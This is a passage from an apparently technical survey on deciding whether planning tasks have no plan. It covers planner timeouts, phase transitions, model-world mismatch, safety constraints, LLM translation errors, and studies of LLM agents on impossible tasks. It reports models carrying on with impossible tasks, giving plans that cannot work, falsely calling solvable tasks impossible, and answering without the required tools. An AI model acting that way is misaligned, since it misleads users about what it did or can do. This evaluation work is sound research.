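Timeouts from three planners are much stronger evidence than a timeout from one only if the planners tend to miss different tasks. Suppose each has a miss rate of 35% and never proves unsolvability. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only $0.35^3$, or about 4%, of solvable tasks, and three timeouts would raise the probability that no plan exists from 10% to 72%. If they all miss the same tasks, the probability stays at 24%, as after one timeout. The formula needs the share of solvable tasks that all three miss *together*, which can't be found by multiplying their separate miss rates unless the misses are independent.

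Multiplying the failure rates of several planners as if they were independent can overstate the evidence that no plan exists, because planners can fail on the same tasks. On Labyrinth, 15 of the 22 planners in that track's results table scored zero. Many planners also share code, and the 65 entries in the competition's classical tracks came from only 24 code bases. In one part of the competition's hierarchical planning track, the best planner solved 545 tasks, and choosing the most successful planner for each domain would have raised the total to only 590.

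Planners written by different people may still rely on the same idea. LPG, for example, repairs a flawed plan step by step, whereas FF searches through states. But LPG starts from FF's relaxed plan, uses a similar heuristic to decide what to repair, and switches to FF if it makes no progress for a long time (Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues, 2014, *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions*).

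Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller show in *Resource-Constrained Planning* when such a shared idea fails. They generated solvable tasks with a limited supply of fuel, energy or money and varied the ratio $C$ of the supply to the minimum needed. As $C$ approached 1, the performance of planners with delete-relaxation heuristics fell dramatically. In a relaxed plan, a truck never uses up its fuel, so the heuristic doesn't account for wasted fuel.

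A user is most likely to suspect that a task is unsolvable when supplies are tight, which is also when these planners tend to fail together on solvable tasks. A planner that works differently is a better check. Nakhost and colleagues' Arvand2, for example, takes long random walks and evaluates the heuristic only at the end of each. It outperformed the others almost everywhere when $C$ was close to 1.

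### Random tasks and the phase transition

The prior probability that a task has no plan matters as much as the miss rate, but standard benchmarks don't help to estimate it, because almost all of their tasks have plans. With randomly generated tasks, researchers can control the share of unsolvable ones by varying the number of actions per variable. As that number grows, the tasks change suddenly from almost all unsolvable to almost all solvable, a change known as a phase transition.

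Bylander found in 1996 that very simple algorithms can decide most random tasks away from the transition. If there are few actions, an algorithm can usually show that no plan exists by finding a part of the goal that no action achieves. If there are many, a simple hill-climbing search usually finds a plan.

Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, studied the harder tasks in between. The smallest had 20 true-or-false variables, and the goal was to reverse all of them. Rintanen used a complete planner to determine which tasks had plans, then gave three faster planners ten minutes for each of those. When every variable appeared equally often in the actions' effects, the hardest solvable tasks had about two actions per variable. Hardly any tasks with so few actions have plans. At the lowest ratios of actions to variables, Rintanen tested up to 50,000 tasks to find a few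 hundred that did.

FF solved nearly all the solvable tasks with 20 variables, but at most 4.3% of the hardest solvable ones with 40. If 99% of all tasks in that hardest group are unsolvable, and FF fails on 96% of the solvable ones, a timeout raises the probability that no plan exists only from 99% to 99.04%. The user would be right to believe that no plan exists, but almost entirely because so few of these tasks have one. With six actions per variable, FF still solved about 90% of the 40-variable tasks, so a timeout there would be much stronger evidence that no plan exists. But almost every task of that kind has a plan, so even after a timeout, a plan probably still exists.

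For tasks with 40 and 60 variables, the complete planner was too slow, so Rintanen counted a task as unsolvable if the SAT-based planner SP found no plan within ten minutes and a maximum plan length. As Rintanen acknowledges, this can only underestimate the share of solvable tasks. The method is good enough to show that the transition becomes steeper as tasks get larger, but not to classify any particular task.

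Rieffel and colleagues generated tasks from two graph problems: visiting every point of a network exactly once, and colouring a network so that neighbours have different colours. The hardest of these tasks did lie at the transition. Hänger (2013) reports in *Phase Transitions in the Solvability of Sokoban* that the most demanding Sokoban tasks also lie in the transition region.

Of the two graph problems, a long run is stronger evidence that no plan exists on the colouring tasks than on the visiting tasks. On the visiting tasks, each planner took roughly as long when a plan existed as when none did, so a long run is weak evidence either way. On the colouring tasks, leaving out the unsolvable ones cut the median running time by a factor of about 1,000 for FF and 100,000 for LPG. If LPG is still running on a colouring task long after it would normally have found a plan, that is considerable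 evidence that none exists.

### Is it worth waiting longer?

If a planner never proves unsolvability, a longer unsuccessful run is stronger evidence that no plan exists, because the miss rate falls as the time limit rises. How much stronger depends on how running times are distributed. If each extra minute lets the planner solve half of the remaining solvable tasks, ten more minutes without a plan multiply the odds that the task is unsolvable by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000.

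But running times in planning often have a heavy tail, meaning a substantial number of tasks take far longer than is typical. SP solved most of the solvable 20-variable tasks in a fraction of a second, but two took 870 and 1,460 seconds. If the miss rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, for instance, doubling the time multiplies the odds that no plan exists by only 1.4, however long the planner has already been running.

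In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman examined whether time limits distort comparisons between planners. They found that any limit above 15 minutes would have given much the same results in their experiments. For those planners and tasks, another 15 minutes without a plan was therefore almost no further evidence that no plan existed, and trying a different kind of planner would have been a better use of the time.

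### Learned predictors

A program can also learn to predict whether a plan exists. Interpreting its answer requires knowing its error rates on both solvable and unsolvable tasks. Suppose it classifies 90% of each kind correctly, and the prior probability that a task is unsolvable is 10%. Out of 1,000 tasks, it correctly flags 90 as unsolvable but also flags 90 solvable ones, so its "unsolvable" answers are right only half the time.

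Correct training data is hard to get. *Learning to Correct Mistakes* (2022) describes a classifier for robots that plan both their actions and their movements. When the search gets stuck, the classifier estimates whether each earlier partial plan could have been completed, so that the planner can jump back to the decision that caused the failure. The training data label a partial plan feasible if the search extended it to a given level, and infeasible otherwise. If the search missed a way to continue, the label is wrong, and the classifier learns to repeat the mistake. Its predictions may still save time, but they don't show that no plan exists.

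Even a particular planner's success can be hard to predict. *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014) tested TorchLight, a tool that analyses a task's structure before search begins. Simple predictions based on this analysis worked fairly well for enforced hill-climbing, but for FF and LAMA none did better than always predicting success. Among tasks where the analysis succeeded for none of the sampled states, FF still solved 74% and LAMA 77%.

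## Does a proof about the model show that the goal is impossible in the world?

A planner works on a model, meaning the planning task as someone has written it down. A proof of unsolvability, even one that another program has carefully checked, shows only that this model has no plan. Whether the goal is also impossible in the real building or computer depends on how the model differs from it.

### When a proof carries over

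The proof carries over if the model allows everything the world allows. More exactly, we must be able to match every real situation with a state of the model so that three conditions hold:

1. The real starting situation matches the initial state.
2. Whenever one real situation can turn into another, some sequence of actions (possibly empty) leads from the first one's state to the second one's.
3. Every situation in which the user has what they want matches a goal state.

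A proof that the model has no plan shows that the goal is impossible in the world if the model is a relaxation of the world, meaning that any real way to reach the goal gives a plan in the model. Such a model may ignore batteries, weights and delays, for example.

A plan works in reality if its own steps do, so the four-step plan for the parcel depends on only four actions. A proof that no plan exists applies to reality only if the model accounts for everything that could happen.

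Suppose room A has a second door that leads straight to C, and whoever wrote the description forgot it. Under the safety rule that the parcel must never be in B, the planner proves that no plan exists, and a checker accepts the certificate. Yet the robot can pick up the parcel, carry it through the second door and drop it in C.

The certificate shows which omissions from the model matter. It is the set of states in which the parcel lies in A, or the robot is in A and holding it. Someone who discovers a new door only has to check whether using it leads out of this set. The door from A to C leads out, since the robot can carry the parcel through it. A second door between B and C does not, because in every state of the set where the robot is in B or C, the parcel is lying in A.

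The opposite error, where the description allows a move that is impossible in the world, doesn't invalidate the proof. If the description includes the door between B and C but the caretaker has locked it, the four-step plan for the original task fails at the third step. The proof that no plan obeys the safety rule still holds, because locking a door only removes options.

| Error in the description | A plan found in the model | A proof that no plan exists |
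|---|---|---|
| Omits the door from A to C | Still works | May not carry over |
| Forbids something the robot can do | Still works | May not carry over |
| Includes a door that is locked | May fail | Carries over |
| Ignores the robot's battery | May fail | Carries over |

If the model omits a crate that blocks the doorway, the plan fails in the world. A trolley missing from the model could roll the parcel into C despite the proof that the goal is impossible. Classical planning also assumes that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the proof doesn't rule out a colleague carrying the parcel to C.

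People usually notice a bad plan when they try to carry it out. If a planner reports that no plan exists because its model omits a door, people have nothing to try, so the omission can go unnoticed for a long time.

Leaving an action out of the model is more dangerous when unsolvability is the desired result. In *Planning Task Shielding*, the goal describes a state that must never occur, and the method searches for the smallest set of changes to the actions that makes the task unsolvable. The result shows that the modelled actions can't produce the bad state, but the real system may still reach it through an action the model leaves out.

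### Unknown facts

Most planners make the *closed-world assumption*, which treats every fact missing from the initial state as false. If the description doesn't list "the door from A to C is unlocked", the planner treats the door as locked. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing fact is unknown, and the agent may have to check it.

Oren Etzioni, Daniel Weld and colleagues at the University of Washington faced this problem in the 1990s with their "softbots", software robots that carried out requests by issuing UNIX commands. A softbot couldn't start with a complete list of the files on a computer, so it couldn't assume that an unlisted file didn't exist. But if any unlisted file might exist, the softbot could never conclude that a file was missing, or that it had printed *all* the files in a directory.

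Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, solved this with *local closed-world knowledge*. Their planner, XII, keeps one database of facts and another that records where the first is complete. Suppose the softbot lists the directory /tex with the command "ls -a", which shows all files, and sees only paper.tex and proofs.tex. It stores these two facts and also records that it now has every file in /tex. To find out whether a statement is true, it applies this rule:

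- If the statement is in the database of facts, use the value stored there.
- If it isn't, but the second database shows that the softbot has complete information on the matter, the statement is false.
- Otherwise, it is unknown.

"thesis.tex is in /tex" is therefore false, but "thesis.tex is in /papers" is unknown. If a user asks for the file and the softbot doesn't find it in /tex, the softbot can conclude that the file isn't in that directory. To conclude that the file doesn't exist on the computer, it needs complete information about every directory where the file could be.

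The softbot can also lose this knowledge. If it knows the length of every file in /papers and then compresses one of them, that file's length becomes unknown. Moving a new file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect, but moving a file out leaves the knowledge intact. XII assumes that no other program changes the files unnoticed, which is often false on a shared computer, so the softbot gave its beliefs expiry dates.

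Knowing where information is complete helps most when the goal is impossible. Golden and colleagues gave the softbot 22 file-handling problems, 13 of which had solutions. With local closed-world knowledge, it finished all 22 and executed 55 actions. Without it, the softbot executed 724 actions and failed to finish eight problems within 100 seconds each, because it kept looking for information that might make an impossible goal achievable. The difference was much smaller on a second set of 14 problems, all solvable, where the softbot executed 55 actions with the knowledge and 140 without it.

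An agent that acts while it plans can also make a solvable task unsolvable. If it deletes the only copy of a file and then proves that it can't print the file, the proof is correct for the current state but not for the state in which the user made the request. Golden and colleagues point out that completeness is hard even to define for such agents. They cite a story in which a man must open one of two doors, with a lady behind one and a tiger behind the other. Opening the lady's door is a successful plan, but no planner can guarantee to find it because the man can't look first. Proving that no plan is guaranteed to work therefore doesn't prove that no plan would work.

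How an agent represents what it doesn't know also matters. The slides *What Does a Household Robot Need To Know?* discuss planners that mark each fact as true, false or unknown. Suppose the parcel is either in C or on a conveyor belt that leads there. Running the belt guarantees that the parcel ends up in C. But a planner with only these three values can't store "in C or on the belt", so it marks both facts as unknown. It then can't derive that running the belt is enough, and may report that no guaranteed plan exists. Using only three values does make planning much easier in the worst case.

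Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, later gave a sound and complete inference method that covers the one the softbots used and is still efficient. An agent with such a method doesn't keep investigating questions that its information already answers.

The same problem now arises in travel planners based on language models. *ATLAS* (2025) describes one in which a checker may find that no itinerary satisfies all the constraints. The system treats this as "impossible with the current information", and another component works out what to search for next. By contrast, the benchmark *TREK* (2026) treats its database as complete. Of its 800 travel requests, 267 are provably infeasible. A third of these name a hotel, attraction or car type that doesn't exist, a third require a direct flight that isn't in the database, and a third have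 too small a budget. Treating the database as complete makes the test easy to score, but outside the benchmark an airline may offer a flight that the database lacks.

### Safety rules that rule out every plan

In the parcel task, a plan exists until we add the safety rule. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) considers what an agent should do in such a case. In one example, a software agent that has to reduce disk usage below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Weld and Etzioni proposed that an agent should refuse an order if the only way to carry it out is to delete valuable files.

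They wrote such rules as *dont-disturb* constraints. Let $W_0$ describe the initial situation and $W_j$ the situation after the $j$-th action. A plan with $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every instance of the condition $C$,

$$W_0 \models C \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C \qquad \text{for } j = 1,\dots,n,$$

where $\models$ means that the condition is true in that situation. The agent must not make $C$ false, but it doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started. If $C$ is "the parcel is not in B" and the parcel starts in A, this is the safety rule from the example. A weaker kind of constraint, *restore*, covers tidiness, such as compressing files again after reading them. Orders take priority over restore constraints, but not over dont-disturb constraints.

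When the planner considers an action that might violate a dont-disturb constraint, it has four options. Suppose the action deletes paper.tex and the constraint protects files that have no backup on tape.

- **Disavow:** keep the action if the harmful condition was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, because paper.tex still exists.
- **Confront:** if the action does harm only under certain conditions, make sure they don't hold. This doesn't apply either, because deleting a file always removes it.
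- **Evade:** change something else so that the action no longer breaks the rule, here by first copying the file to tape.
- **Refuse:** leave the action out and look for another way to achieve the goal.

Refusing an action is only a step in the search. The planner must rule out all the alternatives before it can refuse the whole request on the ground that no safe plan exists. Weld and Etzioni warn that the constraints may make the planner search much deeper or never stop. Their test for violations can also be too cautious when an action's effects contain variables that the planner hasn't yet filled in, so the planner may miss a safe plan. But they note that safe planning can be expressed as ordinary planning, so a complete planner can determine whether a safe plan exists where theirs does not.

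A user who gets no safe plan will usually want to know whether the safety rule is the reason. Running a planner with and without the rule can answer this. Every plan that obeys the rule is also a plan for the task without it, so a proof that the unrestricted task has no plan also proves that the restricted task has none.

| With the rule | Without the rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plan found | Not needed | A safe plan exists |
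| Proved unsolvable | Plan found | Plans exist, but none is safe |
| Any result without a plan | Proved unsolvable | No plan exists at all |
| No plan and no proof | No proof, and no plan that obeys the rule | A safe plan may or may not exist |

For the first row, a validator must confirm that the plan reaches the goal and obeys the rule after every action. The second row needs a valid plan from the unrestricted run, which nobody should carry out, and a proof of unsolvability from the restricted run. The third row needs only one proof, from the unrestricted run. (One combination is missing from the table. If the planner proves the restricted task unsolvable and the unrestricted run is inconclusive, no safe plan exists, but the rule may not be the reason.)

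The parcel task with the safety rule belongs in the second row, because the four-step plan carries the parcel through B and the certificate proves that no safe plan exists. If we also brick up the doorway between B and C, the task moves to the third row, and relaxing the rule would not make the goal reachable.

The last row is easy to confuse with the second. Suppose there is a detour from A to C through two more rooms, D and E, and both searches stop after four actions. The unrestricted search finds the plan through B, but the restricted search finds nothing because the safe plan through D and E has five actions. A user might conclude that the rule makes delivery impossible and drop the rule, when raising the limit to five would have been enough to find the safe plan.

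If several rules or goals conflict, two runs don't show which of them are responsible. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" with the smallest sets of goals that can't be achieved together. It also lists which goals a user could give up to make the task solvable. To prove that three goals form one of these smallest sets, a planner needs a proof that all three can't be achieved together and three plans, each achieving a different pair.

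All these conclusions are about the model, and the model's rule can be wrong. If the real rule forbids only *leaving* the parcel in B, the model's stricter rule makes the goal impossible in the model but not in the world. If the model's rule is too weak, the planner may return an unsafe plan. Missing information can also cause a false refusal. A planner that makes the closed-world assumption treats paper.tex as having no backup unless the description lists one, although the file may be on a tape that nobody mentioned.

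### Errors in translating requests

Many recent systems use a language model to translate a request into a formal task, which they then pass to a planner or another solver. If the translation is wrong, the solver may correctly report that the formal task is unsolvable even though the request was reasonable.

*TripScore* (2025) describes a user planning a trip to Beijing who has an all-day meeting tomorrow and wants to rest on Thursday. The system translated this into a requirement to visit attractions called "Meeting" and "Rest". The solver found no such places in its list and returned "Unsatisfiable".

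A single missing fact can have the same effect. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery task in which the translation listed the package, truck and destination correctly but left out a connection between two locations. The file was valid PDDL, but the truck couldn't move, so no plan existed.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often translations by four small language models (7 to 20 billion parameters) failed on 1,000 tasks that all had plans. Without extra training, only 10% to 38% of the translations that were valid PDDL led to a plan. After training, and with up to five rounds of repair, the best model reached 81%. None of the remaining failures shows that a request was impossible. Suppose one request in ten is impossible and never leads to a plan. If 19% of the others also fail, only about 37% of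 the failures come from impossible requests.

Stronger models do much better, at least on tidy descriptions. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were given the action descriptions and had to fill in the objects, initial state and goal. In one test, all of GPT-4.1 mini's translations were valid PDDL, but only 65% led to a plan. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a planner found a plan for every classical task that the system finished processing. However, most of the descriptions were already structured much like planning tasks, and ordinary users write less precisely.

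Some requests can't be expressed in the planning model at all, for example because it has no fact for what the user wants. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, let language models answer "Goal cannot be expressed" in such cases. They tested six language models from 2025 on 90 goals, half of them expressible, for planning tasks that included video games. Each language model wrongly rejected zero to three of the 45 expressible goals and produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones. A valid proof that one of those formal goals is unsolvable would be about a different goal from the one the user requested.

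Translation errors can also make a task too easy. In *TESS* (2026), an instruction for a household robot to go to the dishwasher "and close it" became a requirement to be close *to* the dishwasher. A planner can satisfy that requirement and leave the door open.

Testing translations with a planner catches errors that make tasks unsolvable more readily than errors that make them too easy. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, describe an agent that writes the whole planning task, including the actions, and revises it with the help of several tools. They ran different versions on 106 tasks:

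| Tools available | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Wrong plan | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Plus syntax checks and a planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Plus a language model that reviews the plan | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

With a planner, fewer tasks ended without a plan but more ended with a wrong one. In one domain, for example, plans often moved a ring that was under another. Checking the plan against the original description removed most of these errors. Laule and colleagues ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

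Repairing a task until it has a plan is risky if the request is impossible. Rosa and colleagues' system treats a correct translation of an impossible request as a failure and sends it back for repair. The language model has instructions to preserve the meaning of the request, but also to make sure the goal is reachable. A second language model checks whether the translation is faithful, but when people reviewed 24 of its judgements, they agreed with only 13.

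*Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals (2025)* describes a planner that reported a kitchen task as unsolvable because its planning model had no action for starting the microwave. Repairing the model was the right response, and a language model proposed the missing action. If the language model finds nothing to fix, the system treats the task as "truly unsolvable", but this second check of the planning model doesn't prove that the task is impossible in the kitchen. If the language model proposes an action that the robot can't perform, the planner may return a plan for a goal that is impossible.

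## Can language-model agents tell an impossible task from one they failed?

A language model can also plan without a planner. It receives a description of the task in words and returns either a plan or the answer that the task can't be done. A model that can also call tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, and read the results is usually called an agent.

When a complete search stops with an empty queue, it can answer "no plan exists" because it has ruled out every plan. A language model generates the same answer from patterns it learned in training, which doesn't guarantee that it has ruled out every plan. It may have found a valid argument, or tried three plans and given up. If the model writes out its argument, for example as an inductive set, someone can check it. Otherwise, a user can only go by how often such answers have been right.

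There are two errors to count. A model misses an impossibility if it returns a plan for an unsolvable task or simply carries on with it. It commits a false abstention if it claims that a solvable task is impossible. A test has to measure both, because a program that answers "impossible" every time never misses an impossible task. If $p$ is again the prior, $d$ the share of unsolvable tasks that the model recognises and $f$ its false-abstention rate, Bayes' rule gives

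$$P(\text{unsolvable} \mid \text{the model answers "impossible"}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

### Tasks that provably have no plan

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They used 100 block-stacking tasks with three to five blocks, and made each goal unreachable by requiring one more block to be on another. The model received the full formal description, which ruled out justifying a plan by counting "A is on B" as true when C is between them. A second version replaced the names with random strings.

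| Output of o1-preview | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable tasks: correctly called impossible | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable tasks: empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable tasks: full plan, which cannot work | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable tasks: falsely called impossible | 0% | 11.5% |

Valmeekam and colleagues counted the empty plans as errors, since an empty plan is correct only if the goal is true at the start. Earlier language models rarely called a task impossible, whether or not it was solvable.

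With ordinary names, o1-preview made no false claim on 600 solvable tasks, so its answer "impossible" was strong evidence. With random strings it was almost worthless. Out of 1,000 tasks of which 100 are unsolvable, the model would correctly flag 16 and falsely flag about 104, so the answer "impossible" would raise the probability from 10% to only 13%. Renaming the blocks can't change whether a plan exists. The model's answers therefore depended on more than the structure of the task. (The prompts differed too, since only the version with random strings included a worked example.)

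*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) found very few cases in which an agent wrongly abstained on a solvable task, and more in which it missed that a task was impossible. The study described 50 tasks in ordinary language and used a hidden formal version of each to determine whether a plan existed. Ten tasks had no plan. In one delivery task, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. In another task, a robot had to move balls, but at the start neither of its grippers was free and neither held a ball.

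The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Each model wrote complete plans under six prompting methods and acted step by step under three agent designs. All the instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable. The 36 combinations of model and method produced 360 runs on unsolvable tasks and 1,440 on solvable ones.

The systems recognised the impossibility in 32 of the 360 runs, or 9%. No combination recognised more than four of the ten tasks as impossible. Of the 22 correct answers from the prompting methods, 13 concerned the robot with the useless grippers. One agent design, which used a second call to the same model to review every proposed action, recognised none of the impossible tasks. When the step-by-step agents missed an impossibility, the run ended about nine times in ten because they tried an action whose preconditions did not hold.

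The models falsely abstained once in 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. At these rates, and with a 10% prior that a task is unsolvable, the answer "impossible" would be right about 93% of the time, although that figure depends heavily on the single false abstention. When a model doesn't answer "impossible", the probability that the task is unsolvable falls only from 10% to 9%. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a reasoning model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because the prompting methods were designed for such models. There were also only ten unsolvable tasks, so one unusually easy task has a large effect on the result.

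### Missing tools and missing information

A task may be impossible for an agent because the agent lacks a tool. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 such tasks from four existing collections of solvable tasks. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve the original tasks, kept those where the successful runs all used some of the same tools, and removed those tools.

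Even if three successful runs all use the same tool, another solution might not need it, so two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job, such as a wiki in place of a dictionary. In two more, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models. The instructions told the models to judge first whether the available tools were enough and, if they were not, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. They also forbade answering from memory or improvising with unrelated tools. Averaged over the four collections, GPT-5.5, the best of the nine, still carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with 73.9%. On simulated customer-service conversations, one model carried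 on 99% of the time. Runs that carried on and failed used two to five times as much text as runs that stopped.

Reasoning before answering cut the continuation rate of two mid-sized Qwen models by about 15 percentage points but raised that of the largest from 40.0% to 44.7%. When it reasoned, the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try, instead of replying briefly that it had no suitable tool. Part of the increase may therefore come from the scoring, since a user might find such a suggestion as useful as a refusal.

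Splitting the work between two models made a much larger difference. One model breaks the task down and identifies the capabilities it needs, and the other carries out the steps.

| Model that plans | Continuation rate alone | With a second model to carry out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
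| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the planning stage reveals a missing tool before the agent acts. That is plausible, but oddly, the two models that did worst alone became the best planners. The researchers tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that stops far too readily would score just as well. Testing a pair with a 2.6% continuation rate on the solvable original tasks as well would show whether it can tell the two kinds apart.

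Some models also gave correct answers without the tools. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 such cases by hand. In 91 of them, the model answered directly without calling any required tool, perhaps because it had seen these public test questions in training. It is unclear how common this was, because the paper's count of correctly completed impossible tasks equals, for every model, the number of tasks on which the model carried on, which can't be right if some of those runs failed.

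How often models recognise an impossible task also depends on what makes it impossible. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 100 solvable tasks into 400 unsolvable ones by adding contradictory requirements, leaving out information, removing a tool or withholding an image or video. The table shows the refusal rates, in per cent, of six of the 12 models they tested.

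| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 61 | 10 | 2 | 44 |

Each of the 12 models refused 60% to 80% of the contradictory tasks. A contradiction is in the text, whereas to notice a missing tool, the model has to work out what the task requires and compare that with what it has. The results for the other types vary so much that an average would be a poor guide to any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had the best result of the 12 models on missing information and the worst on missing images.

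The missing-information category is also debatable, because a user could often supply what is missing if the agent asked. Unlike the block-stacking tasks, these tasks have no formal model that could be used to prove them unsolvable.

Sun and colleagues' test of broken tools gives some idea of how common false abstention is. In 300 cases, a tool returned an error but a substitute was available, and no model refused to act in more than 2% of them. So these models, too, are much more likely to continue with an impossible task than to give up on a possible one.

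### The river-crossing dispute

Researchers can also mistake an impossible task for one that a model failed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once puzzles passed a certain size, and presented this as a sign of fundamental limits. Some commentators went further. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, pointed out that Claude could barely manage the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, a puzzle that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn to solve.

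Most of the argument was about two of the four puzzles. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their managers (whom the paper calls "agents") have to cross a river in a small boat that can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's manager unless their own manager is there too. The original tests included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. These have no solution, but the scoring marked the models as having failed them.

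**Why six pairs cannot cross.** The proof needs only an inductive set. If there are managers on both banks, every actor has to be with their own manager, so each bank holds only complete pairs. Consider the following situations between crossings:

1. All the managers are on the starting bank.
2. There are managers on both banks, the boat is on the far bank, and at least three pairs are on the starting bank.
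3. There are managers on both banks, the boat is on the starting bank, and at least four pairs are there with it.

No legal crossing leads out of this set. In situation 1, actors can cross without changing where the managers are. If managers cross, at most three fit in the boat, so at least three stay behind, which gives situation 2. From there, the boat must bring back either all the managers on the far bank, which gives situation 1, or exactly one pair (two don't fit), which gives situation 3. In situation 3, at least one manager has to stay behind, so only one pair can cross, which gives situation 2 again. The puzzle starts in situation 1, and the set doesn't contain the goal, so no solution exists. The puzzle with five pairs does have a solution, and the proof fails there at the first step because three managers can cross and leave only two behind.

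A computer could also have settled the matter by exhaustive search, since twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible arrangements.

The prompt asked for a complete list of moves as the final answer and did not mention that there might be none. A model that noticed the impossibility would therefore have scored no better than one that listed illegal crossings. Lawsen (2025) pointed out the error within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen also wrote that models got zero for correctly recognising unsolvable puzzles, but gave no examples of a model doing so.

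Kellogg (2025) reports in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* that Lawsen submitted this comment as a joke, with Claude as the main author, and that it spread widely because some of its objections were sound. Shin (2025) presented it to a journal club as research from Anthropic and had to publish a correction in November. Anyone can check the proof behind the objection about river crossings, so that objection doesn't depend on who wrote it or why.

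Every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution, but a tower of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out all of them. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens (pieces of text) per move. At that rate, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000, but 13 disks take about 82,000. An earlier version of the comment put the maximum at six or seven disks, on the mistaken assumption that models repeat the whole list of moves at each step of their reasoning.

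The corrected estimate weakens Lawsen's argument, because most models failed with eight disks or fewer, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen replied that models sometimes cut a long answer short on purpose, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models were very accurate even with 15 disks, though there were too few trials for reliable statistics. An answer cut short because of its length is comparable to a planner's timeout, but the original scoring counted it as a failure of reasoning.

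Shojaee and colleagues later revised the paper, dropping towers with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They say these crossings need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure, but they don't state plainly that the crossings they removed had no solution. They maintain their main conclusions because models mostly failed river crossings starting at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255, long before the model could have run out of space.

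*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable river crossings. With a boat for four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, right next to the impossible cases, because such a boat can get at most five pairs across. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model was asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of long answers, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They usually made no illegal moves, but they moved disks back and forth without ever finishing.

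Both sides were therefore partly right. The results for six or more pairs don't measure how well the models reason, and output length does not fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. These results all come from early-2025 models that had to write out every move without running a program.

**False claims of impossibility.** Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave solvable river-crossing puzzles to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without letting it run code. In some cases, including five pairs with a boat for three, the model produced long, flawed reasoning and then confidently declared the puzzle "logically impossible". That answer would have been correct for six pairs with the same boat. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so it shows only that a reasoning model can make this mistake.

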